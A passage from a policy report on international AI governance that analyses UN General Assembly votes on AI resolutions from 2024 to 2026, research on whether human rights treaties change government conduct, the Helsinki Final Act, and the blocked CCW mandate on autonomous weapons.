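A year later the committee voted on a similar resolution, again led by the Netherlands and South Korea, and this time the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting no. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that the text might lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution covered the same subject and was still non-binding, but the American administration had changed. This suggests that who governs in Washington can matter more than how a text is worded.

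In 2025 the committee also voted on a narrower text, about the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against. The opponents included the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. France and Britain had not voted against the general text on military AI. China did not vote against either text.

Support thus seems to fall as a text moves closer to particular weapons, and more of the states that own the technology seem to oppose it. The pattern is not conclusive, because nuclear powers often vote against disarmament texts in the Assembly, whether or not they involve AI. A resolution on autonomous weapons that same autumn also won 156 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But if six nuclear-armed governments vote against a non-binding text about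 risks, a binding limit on the same systems would presumably be even harder to agree on.

The table shows the three governments' positions on each text. Tallies list votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. "Yes or absent" means that a government neither voted no nor abstained.

| Date | Text | Result | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 78/265, safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote | Sponsor | Co-sponsor | Did not object |
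| July 2024 | 78/311, AI capacity-building | No vote | Supported | Sponsor | Did not object |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote | Did not object | Did not object | Tried to amend the Pact that contains it |
| November 2024 | AI in the military domain (First Committee) | 165–2–6 | Yes | Yes or absent | No |
| August 2025 | 79/325, scientific panel and dialogue | No vote | Did not object | Did not object | Did not object |
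| Late 2025 | AI in the military domain (First Committee) | 5 against | No | Did not vote no | No |
| Late 2025 | AI in nuclear command (First Committee) | 118 for, 9 against | No | Did not vote no | No |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | No | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| November 2026 | UN role in AI governance (Second Committee) | 79–57–47 | No | Not reported | Sponsor |

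China has been the most consistent of the three, with no known votes against any of the texts. Russia opposed the texts on military AI but accepted most of the civilian ones. The United States went from leading work on the subject to opposing almost every text on it in less than two years.

### The Russian text of November 2026

The Second Committee handles economic and financial matters and, like the First, includes all the Assembly's members. In late November 2026 it took up a Russian draft on the work of the scientific panel and the global dialogue, which had just finished their first yearly cycle. The committee approved the draft with 79 in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN press release *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International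 Trade*.

Russian media reported 42 abstentions, citing Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov. The UN's figure is more likely to be right because it implies that 183 governments took part, the same number as in a vote on sand and dust storms at the same meeting and one fewer than in a vote on trade. Chumakov's figure would mean that five governments skipped this vote but took part in the other two.

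Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-paragraph Russian draft, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Like the American and Chinese resolutions, it left out military uses. It affirmed the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI and called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. It also stated that AI should not be the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026).

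Much of the Russian draft resembled earlier texts. Kommersant quotes a clause under which human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and the American resolution of 2024 contains almost exactly the same words. The United States and the EU were therefore voting against a draft that included language the United States had written and the EU had accepted. Russia based the draft partly on the Global Digital Compact, although two years earlier it had tried to change the Pact for the Future, which contains the Compact.

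Much of the argument was about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance in that process. Ireland may have meant the review of the Compact, due in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

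Chumakov acknowledged similar complaints before the vote, telling the committee that other governments had accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations and of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the global dialogue. Selective quotation matters at the UN because whoever chooses the quotations gets some control over later texts. The co-chairs write the summary, and no government has to agree with it. But if the Assembly repeats a sentence from it in a resolution, members have adopted that wording, and a diplomat can cite it in the next negotiation as already settled.

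The choice of forum matters for a similar reason. Companies, researchers and campaigners can speak in the global dialogue, but only governments negotiate in the Second Committee. The EU had praised the dialogue in 2025 for including participants other than governments. A follow-up resolution every autumn would give governments, especially the one drafting it, more say in stating what the dialogue had concluded. Russia denied that its text duplicated any process.

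Some objections were about content. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, since Chumakov said critics thought the draft emphasised it too much. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had encouraged open models, so the complaint did not necessarily mean that Washington disliked them. But Chinese companies release many of the best open models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep private, so UN language favouring open source could help China's industry more than America's.

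Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most problematic passages and had not set out to split the consensus. In his account, the West objected to the draft's priority for developing countries and its concern about concentrated technology. But developing countries were not united behind the draft. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, and the text won only 79 votes, some from countries outside the group, such as Russia, Belarus and Mexico, so more than 50 members must have voted no, abstained or stayed away. Paraguay voted no. Zambia abstained over resources rather than AI policy, because nobody had secured money to help poorer countries take part in the next global dialogue.

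The 79 supporters were only 43% of the governments taking part, but abstentions do not count against a text. The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

### The effect of sponsors and governments

The change of government in Washington and the identity of the sponsor could each explain the November split. The earlier votes help to separate these two explanations.

The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan must have voted no because of something about the Russian text or the way Russia had brought it forward. The change of American president does not account for their votes, since none of them joined the United States in opposing the panel's members in February, and the EU had welcomed the panel's creation. Russian sponsorship cannot explain the American vote in February, because Spain and Costa Rica, neither of them a rival of the United States, had led the negotiations on the panel.

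Recorded votes are now routine in the Second Committee. Members voted on 12 of the 13 texts at the November meeting on AI and on nine of the 12 at the previous meeting, with the United States opposing several, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The texts at that earlier meeting covered subjects such as entrepreneurship, investment and tax cooperation. The trade resolution passed by 134 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. The dust storm text passed by 179 to 3, and the United States objected to its mention of meetings in Tehran. Even a text on consumer product safety drew two votes against in November 2025, according to the UN General Assembly.

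The United States therefore opposes texts in this committee almost habitually, so one more American vote against reveals little about AI. The total of 57 votes against is more informative because it includes governments that normally let such texts pass, among them Switzerland and Norway.

It is unclear how much of that opposition was about Russia itself. Many Western governments have avoided supporting Russian initiatives at the UN since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some may have voted no without much interest in the paragraphs. The content probably mattered too. "Technology transfer" could mean companies handing over valuable knowledge, and a warning about a few dominant companies is plainly aimed at American ones. Governments may also prefer to call an objection procedural than argue publicly against help for poor countries. A better test would be for a country such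 as Costa Rica to sponsor the same draft, which none has done.

The dispute still fits some explanations of endorsement better than others. The wish to shape the text has the most support, since members argued over who could summarise a meeting, which sentences to quote and where to continue the discussion. Hidden disagreement also played a part, because in 2024 one government could read "global dialogue" as an occasional conference and another as the beginning of a world authority. Those readings led to different votes once the dialogue had met and somebody proposed to build on it. Reputation alone fits less well, since a government that cared about nothing else would have had little reason to oppose a text full of good intentions towards developing countries.

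The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the American resolution of 2024 has remained popular. On 31 August 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution from Tajikistan that made that date the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, starting in 2027, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution*. An international day does not create a body or give anyone a new role in governing AI.

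### Votes and willingness to be bound

Governments without frontier developers have the least to lose by voting for any of these non-binding texts. Most of the 79 governments that supported the Russian draft have no company that a frontier safety threshold would restrain. North Korea co-sponsored a text calling for the protection of human rights throughout the life cycle of AI, but that is not a sound basis for inferring anything about North Korean policy.

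Refusing to endorse a text generally shows more about a government's position than signing one, but only about its position on that text. The EU voted against the Russian text while enforcing at home the most demanding frontier AI rules that any government had adopted. In September 2026, two months before the vote, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Assembly that countries must "build the capacity to audit these models", according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The EU's vote does not mean that it is less willing than North Korea to accept rules on AI.

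The American position is less clear. Xinhua reported that in the same debate Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and said his country would try to keep its lead safely and responsibly. That rejection and the votes on military AI and on the panel are strong evidence that his administration would refuse a threshold that the UN wrote or policed. They are weaker evidence about a threshold negotiated with a few other governments, since a state can dislike the UN as a forum and still want a rival to accept limits. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow negotiated their main limits on nuclear missiles with each other, not in the General Assembly.

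The tallies also give every member the same weight, although most frontier developers are in the United States and China. A threshold accepted by the other 191 members but not by those two would cover very few frontier developers. The United States voted against the Russian draft, and neither EconoTimes nor the Russian reports give China's vote.

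## What governments do after signing: statistical studies of human rights treaties

The oldest of the shared AI principles dates from 2019, and nobody has measured year by year how well governments keep it. Governments have been ratifying human rights treaties since about 1950, however, and researchers have compared their promises with their conduct. Many of these governments showed little sign of intending to keep the treaties they ratified.

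Researchers have studied the UN Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987, more closely than any other human rights treaty. It should be more effective than an AI principle because it is legally binding and defines torture as severe pain or suffering that an official inflicts on purpose, for instance to get a confession. If governments ratify such a text and go on torturing, the lack of a definition can't be the only reason AI principles are easy to ignore.

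### Ratification and repression

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compared treaty ratification with government conduct in 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament. In a simple comparison, countries that had ratified a treaty usually had better records than those that had not. But the gap was small, and for torture she described the two groups as nearly impossible to tell apart.

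In a simple comparison, the effects of other things, such as wealth, also look like effects of treaties. Hathaway therefore predicted each country's rating from its income, level of democracy, wars, previous year's rating and other factors, and checked whether the time since ratification improved the prediction. It made no detectable difference in eight of her ten tests of UN treaties. In the other two, on genocide and torture, ratifying countries did worse than expected. Neither result was statistically significant when she changed how she accounted for lasting differences between countries, so her evidence that treaties fail to improve conduct is much stronger than her evidence that they harm it. Full democracies did better than expected in three of eight tests and worse in two, both on torture.

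Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They graded each country's use of political murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, using reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Countries tended to be more repressive if they had ratified more of the six main UN treaties, and less repressive if their citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The table gives their estimates of the chance that an otherwise average autocracy falls in the middle grade, "widespread repression".

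| Links to international NGOs | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 46% |
| Average | 28% | 42% |
| Strong | 24% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify human rights treaties for show, and may even use them as cover for abuses, but the same treaties help campaigners put pressure on those governments.

The evidence for the first half of the paradox is weaker than for the second. When the two researchers controlled for differences between years, the estimated effect of treaties fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for NGOs held up. But the NGO result may partly reflect reverse causation, because a government that represses less probably lets more of its citizens join international organisations.

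### Which dictatorships sign

All such comparisons face a selection problem, because states that sign a treaty already differ from those that don't. Among democracies, this makes the treaty seem more effective than it is. A government that never tortures can ratify a ban on torture without changing its behavior, so ratifiers would have better records even if the treaty had no effect.

Dictatorships that torture more have been more likely to sign the Convention against Torture. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, examined 119 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996, of which 46 signed the convention. He argued that the number of legal political parties explains both the torture and the signature. In a one-party state, people are usually too frightened to oppose the government, so it has fewer opponents to torture, and no organised group can ask it for concessions. Where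 a dictator tolerates several parties, some critics go further than he allows and are tortured, while the parties press the government to sign.

Dictatorships with several parties were two to three times as likely as other dictatorships to sign in a given year. After Vreeland controlled for parties and other factors, torture no longer helped predict signing.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 one-party dictatorships, of which 20% torture heavily and 25% sign, and 100 multiparty ones, of which 40% torture heavily and 50% sign. Within each group, heavy torturers are just as likely to sign as the rest. The 75 signers would then include 25 heavy torturers, or 33%, while the 125 non-signers would include 35, or 28%. The signers look worse even though signing is unrelated to torture within each group.

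Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, doubted that opposition parties would push for the treaty if it does not restrain dictators. They argued that a dictator signs to frighten his opponents. The Convention makes it easier for foreign courts to try former officials, so a ruler who signs and goes on torturing has more to lose if he falls from power. This shows his opponents that he will fight to stay, and they give up sooner.

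Hollyer and Rosendorff's data cover 129 authoritarian regimes in the same years. Before signing, the eventual signatories scored between a third and a half of a standard deviation higher on two torture scales than regimes that never signed. Signatory regimes also collapsed at about half the rate of otherwise similar ones. That fits the theory, but Hollyer and Rosendorff warned that signing may not have caused the difference, since an already secure regime may feel freer to sign.

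Chile's experience partly fits each theory. Augusto Pinochet legalised parties in 1987, signed the Convention that year and ratified it in 1988, as Vreeland would expect. A decade later, British and Spanish courts used the Convention against him, so signing carried the personal risk that Hollyer and Rosendorff describe. But if he meant his signature as a threat, it failed, because he lost a referendum in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990.

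Both theories are about audiences at home. Hathaway had suggested that countries also sign for an audience abroad, because where monitoring is weak they can be rewarded for the positions they take, whatever they do afterward. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, reported an objection from the political scientist Beth Simmons and others that Western governments have little reason to reward such obvious insincerity and that there is no evidence they do. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite a study in which Nielsen and Simmons could not find even State Department praise for governments that signed.

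This weakens the explanation that governments endorse principles to improve their reputation without giving anything up, though perhaps not by much. If a government gives up almost nothing by signing, it needs hardly any reward to sign. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer found in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that states with very bad human rights records ratify at about the same rate as states with good ones, which is what we would expect if ratifying required them to give up very little.

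Whether a government accepts the Convention's optional articles is more revealing than whether it joins. A committee of ten experts reads each member government's reports, but it can consider complaints from other governments only if the accused country has accepted Article 21, and complaints from individuals only if that country has accepted Article 22. Vreeland counted 122 dictatorships between 1984 and 1996, of which 46 signed the Convention and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted the two articles. China and Saudi Arabia, both parties to the Convention, have also refused to let the committee open inquiries into them on its own initiative.

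Most of these governments therefore accepted an exact definition and a legal duty, but not outside scrutiny. This suggests that defining the terms of an AI principle may not be enough to turn it into a working rule. Accepting scrutiny did not guarantee compliance either. Algeria accepted both articles in 1989, and Hathaway later named it among the ratifiers with horrific abuses on record. The committee could write reports about Algeria but had no power to punish it.

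### How stricter reporting can hide improvement

These studies rely on written reports of abuse, and the monitors who write them have adopted stricter standards over time. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that monitors now look harder for abuse, in more places, and count more kinds of treatment as abuse. Amnesty International, for example, at first concentrated on political prisoners. Guatemalan state agents abducted opponents throughout the 1960s and early 1970s, but Amnesty did not document the practice until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

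Suppose police in some country torture 100 people in 1985 and 80 in 2005, and monitors detect 30% of the cases in the first year and 60% in the second. Reported cases would rise from 30 to 48, although the true number fell by a fifth. If the government had ratified a treaty in 1990, a researcher might conclude that ratification had increased torture.

Fariss built a statistical model that lets the monitors' standard change over time. His baseline was records of extreme events such as genocide and mass killing, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. By the model's estimates, governments' respect for human rights had improved, and countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture had better records, not worse. He found the same for human rights treaties more generally in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017).

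This could explain why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's estimate shrank when they controlled for individual years. Countries joined more treaties over the same decades in which the reports became stricter, so in a model without controls for time, the estimated effect of treaties may include the effect of stricter reporting. The criticism applies less directly to Hathaway, who controlled for a steady trend.

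Fariss's correction has critics too. PoliSciData's *Human Rights Scores Depend on Model Assumptions, Not Reality* summarises a 2018 paper by David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov, who replaced the real indicators for common abuses, such as torture, with random numbers. The model produced the same improving trend. When they gave every type of abuse equal influence on the result, the trend disappeared. Fariss replied that their critique contained many factual errors and did little to show that human rights were not improving.

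The dispute is mainly about whether a fall in massacres is good evidence of a fall in everyday torture, since a government may stop massacres and continue to torture. Better measurement also doesn't solve the selection problem, because governments that were going to improve anyway may have been more willing to ratify. The claim that treaties worsen governments' human rights practices now looks weak, but nobody has clearly shown that they improve the average government's practices.

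### Where treaties change conduct

A treaty can have a real effect in some countries even when its average effect is small. Simmons made this case in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that governments mostly ratify treaties because they intend to comply. She called the exceptions, which sign and then carry on much as before, "false positives", and noted that they tend to be authoritarian. According to Hollyer and Rosendorff, she found that the Convention against Torture reduces torture everywhere except in the most stable democracies and autocracies.

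Her explanation is that treaties work through people inside the country, who need both a reason to use the treaty and the means to do so. Citizens of a stable democracy have courts and a free press, but relatively little torture to complain about. Citizens of a stable autocracy have many abuses to challenge but no safe way to challenge them. People in countries between these extremes, often those moving towards democracy, have both a reason and the means. They can take a case to court or organise a campaign, citing the promise their government made in the treaty.

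Egypt shows how little formal changes can achieve without the means to carry them out. It ratified the Convention in 1986 and told the UN committee that the police were now studying it in training. In Vreeland's data, torture there is rated common from 1988 to 1994 and "prevalent", the highest grade, in 1995.

Courts may also influence which governments sign. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, argued that researchers should treat ratifying and complying as a single choice. A government that expects its own judges to enforce a treaty has to consider compliance before ratifying, while a government with obedient judges can sign almost any treaty. According to Hollyer and Rosendorff, Powell and Staton also found that in an average year 83% of the Convention's parties violated at least one provision and 42% did so systematically.

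### The Helsinki Final Act

The main counterexample to this poor record is the Helsinki Final Act, which had no legal force. The Soviet Union and its allies signed it on 1 August 1975 with the United States, Canada and most of Europe, 35 states in all. Soviet leaders mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. In return they accepted a promise to "respect human rights and fundamental freedoms", along with clauses on travel and the exchange of information. Another principle forbade interference in a state's internal affairs, so each side could find support in the text for its own reading.

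Some Soviet leaders worried about the human rights clauses. Anatoly Dobrynin, then ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house.

Soviet newspapers printed the text of the Helsinki Final Act, and citizens began to quote it. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of abuses and sent them to the governments that had signed. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, which cited the Final Act. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance. The Final Act provided for follow-up meetings, and at the first, in Belgrade in 1977–78, American delegates raised the cases of individual dissidents.

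In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that these events helped bring down communist rule. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite him as a rare forerunner of their argument. The governments made an empty promise when they signed, but it gave opponents at home and abroad a standard that those governments had publicly accepted. It was more embarrassing to punish people for asking the state to keep its word than for opposing socialism.

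There are good reasons to doubt how much the Act achieved. Dissidents in Moscow had been circulating a journal of human rights abuses since 1968, seven years before the Act was signed. Charter 77 also relied on two UN human rights covenants, which are legally binding. The Polish trade union Solidarity grew out of strikes in 1980 that began over food prices and the sacking of a worker. By the end of the 1980s the Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and Mikhail Gorbachev decided not to use force to save the allied governments. Communist rule might well have ended in much the same way without the Act.

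Thomas's defenders can reply that the Act influenced what the opposition demanded and what the West expected of a reforming Soviet leader, even if it didn't cause the crisis. That is plausible but very hard to test with a single case. Romania also signed the Act, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government remained one of the most repressive in the bloc until it fell in December 1989.

The effect was also slow. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and by 1982 arrests and forced emigration had left so few members of the Moscow group at liberty that it disbanded. A statistical study ending that year would have recorded the Soviet Union as a signatory whose conduct had worsened. The data used by Vreeland and by Hollyer and Rosendorff cover only twelve years, so they could easily miss effects that take this long. But a government that hopes to limit frontier models may not be able to wait fourteen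 years.

### What carries over to AI principles

The evidence on human rights treaties applies most directly to promises about how a government treats its own people, such as UNESCO's clause on mass surveillance. A Chinese or Russian citizen who invoked that clause would face the same obstacles as a torture victim in a stable autocracy, and would have a much weaker text to cite.

Frontier AI safety differs from human rights because the harm can cross borders. Hathaway noted that governments have little incentive to police each other's human rights violations, because abuse of a country's own citizens does not directly harm other states. They also have no sensible way to retaliate, since doing so in kind would mean abusing their own citizens. If one country's developer released a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, people elsewhere could die, so other governments would have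 a strong reason to object. They could also retaliate by lifting the limits on their own developers. Hollyer and Rosendorff make the related point that states have more reason to comply with treaties on trade, security and the environment, because they gain from mutual restraint.

That makes the human rights record look too pessimistic for frontier AI, but governments would also have stronger reasons to cheat. A government gains no military or commercial lead over its rivals by torturing prisoners, but it might gain one by secretly training a model above an agreed limit. The treaty studies can't show whether this incentive to cheat would outweigh governments' stronger reasons to watch each other.

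Whether governments kept an AI agreement would depend largely on how easily outsiders could detect a breach. Hathaway contrasts human rights treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Information about compliance with that rule is readily available, and Simmons found that accepting it influenced governments' behavior. Torture is hard to observe, but victims and their relatives may eventually talk. A secret training run might have no such witnesses, so an AI threshold without verification could be even harder to police than the Convention against Torture.

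Also, not all the countries that matter have the courts and campaigners that seem to make treaties effective. The United States has both, but its judges cannot enforce a G20 principle against a developer. China has no independent courts and restricts the groups that might campaign. In the Soviet case, foreign governments partly made up for such limits by raising abuses at regular meetings, but the G20's 2019 annex came without any follow-up. Orlov's group could also name a prisoner, while a critic would find it much harder to identify a specific breach of "robust, secure and safe".

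Anyone who studies whether AI principles change conduct will also face Fariss's problem. Suppose one signatory sets up an institute to test models and publishes every dangerous failure it finds, while another tests nothing. A count of reported failures would make the first country look far more reckless than the second.

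## Autonomous weapons: from agreed principles to a blocked treaty mandate

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are a closer test than human rights treaties of whether AI principles can become rules. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, accepted eleven guiding principles on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator. The United States, Russia and China joined that consensus. Seven years later most of the parties wanted to negotiate a treaty on these weapons, but the conference held to decide this could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

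### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The convention contains general terms, and its five protocols deal with particular weapons or their effects, including mines, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons hoped to add a sixth. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia or the United States could have let the others write one and then declined to join. Their resistance suggests that they expected a protocol to harm their interests even if they stayed out, perhaps by making such weapons harder to defend in public.

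The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The Guardian reported that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years (summarised in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*). The parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing up explosives after a war.

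Russia used the rule several times in November 2026. Two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda because Russia wanted observers, including the EU, to speak only at the end of the day. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia then blocked the agenda of the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November. According to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, delegates worked informally all week and never adopted an agenda (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Some of the obstruction was therefore about Ukraine and would probably have occurred whatever the conference was discussing.

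### What the eleven principles leave open

Experts met informally to discuss autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That group agreed on ten principles in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. The parties endorsed all eleven that November.

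The most important principles concern the human role. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because people cannot transfer accountability to machines. Another is that human-machine interaction should ensure that a weapon's use complies with international law. This interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages" of the weapon's life.

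Neither principle specifies how much human control is enough, so a government could accept both and still use an armed drone in any of three ways. In the first, an operator looks at each target and approves each shot. In the second, the drone chooses its targets while an operator watches and can call it off. In the third, a commander tells the drone to destroy any tank in a valley and has no further contact with it. In all three cases, a person is responsible for the decision to launch, and people have interacted with the machine at some stage, even if only when engineers tested its software.

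The principles also make the "quality and extent" of human involvement depend on a range of factors, including the operational context. This is sensible, since a ship defending itself against missiles has seconds to react, while a patrol looking for vehicles may have hours. But it also leaves each military to judge its own context.

### The draft text and its weakening in September 2026

In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a more specific task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented.

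By December 2025 this draft went well beyond the principles. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. It bans the use of such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists ways to provide it:

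- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

This is much closer to a rule than anything in the G20 or UNESCO texts, because an inspector could ask a commander what limits he had set on duration and area. But the draft contains no numbers, so an army could claim to have set limits whether it let drones search for targets for ten minutes over one square kilometre or for two days over a whole province. The list also begins with "should", and many of the firmer clauses repeat existing law, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons.

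In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, the number ready to negotiate had passed 70, including 66 CCW parties, according to the campaigners' count in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

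Meanwhile the draft was losing content. Participants at a January 2026 meeting complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Before the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argued for keeping what remained and adding two rules. Its working paper (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Outsiders could check a rule against targeting people more easily than a duty to exercise appropriate control.

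The expert group finished on 4 September and adopted its report by consensus. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Campaigners blamed the United States and Russia. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the report was "a monumental result", but admitted that every delegation had made difficult concessions.

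He had some reason to be pleased, because the group had agreed on a definition. He put on record that it depends on what a weapon "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. He also explained an exception for targets that people have chosen. A weapon can fall outside the definition if officers send it against a particular enemy formation they have picked out, but it falls inside if they give it only a category, such as tanks, and it chooses which ones to attack. Rivals can therefore agree on a definition of a contested AI term, which the theory of hidden disagreement would not lead us to expect.

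But they accepted the definition partly because it didn't commit them to anything. Turkey explained its consent in unusual detail on the last day. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, that "must" referred only to duties a state already had, and that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard. It also repeated its view that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. A few days later, Austria argued that the same text should be the basis for negotiating one.

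Both governments had joined the same consensus. They disagreed openly, and Turkey asked for its statement to go on the CCW's website. The consensus held because nobody yet had to act on either reading of the text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced the consensus of 128 states before the text was public.

### How the mandate changed, draft by draft

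The group's mandate expired in 2026, so the review conference had to decide what to do next. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year.

Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, followed the wording through the week. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the following sequence.

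| Time | What states would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" | A binding protocol | Legal rules on autonomous weapons |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Mainly clarification of existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | "framework protocol" | Existing law set out in detail, with further rules "where appropriate" |
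| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an "instrument" that might become one, then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements | Unsettled |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument" | "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" | Unspecified |

The last row is well supported. The legal news service Jurist, citing the conference's draft final document, reports a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, with its legal status left for later. Rauf separately reported that "negotiate" was replaced, and said that "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. The intermediate versions rest mainly on Løvold's account, since delegates were reading them off a screen in a closed meeting. He has a clear view of who was to blame, but his order of the changes is plausible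 and fits the result.

Negotiators added qualifiers to the draft before they removed its main nouns and verbs. By Thursday the text provided for new rules only "where necessary", so a government could have negotiated for two years and then concluded that none were necessary. Russia still objected, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 2:00 on Saturday the draft left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The remaining dispute was over a verb and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which comes almost unchanged from the convention's full title.

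"Elaborate" can mean much the same as "negotiate" in diplomatic English, so Russia may have gained little legally from the change. The argument over the wording suggests that Russia expected other governments to quote "negotiate" later as proof that Russia had agreed to a treaty process.

The supporters also gave way. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they had feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’*). Russia had something to lose too, because a collapse of the talks would have given the majority a stronger reason to move to a forum where Russia has no veto. In September its delegation had called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing the matter elsewhere would be counterproductive. The risk of a move is probably why Russia accepted any mandate at all, which fits the explanation that governments join a process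 to shape the text.

### Military interest and political values

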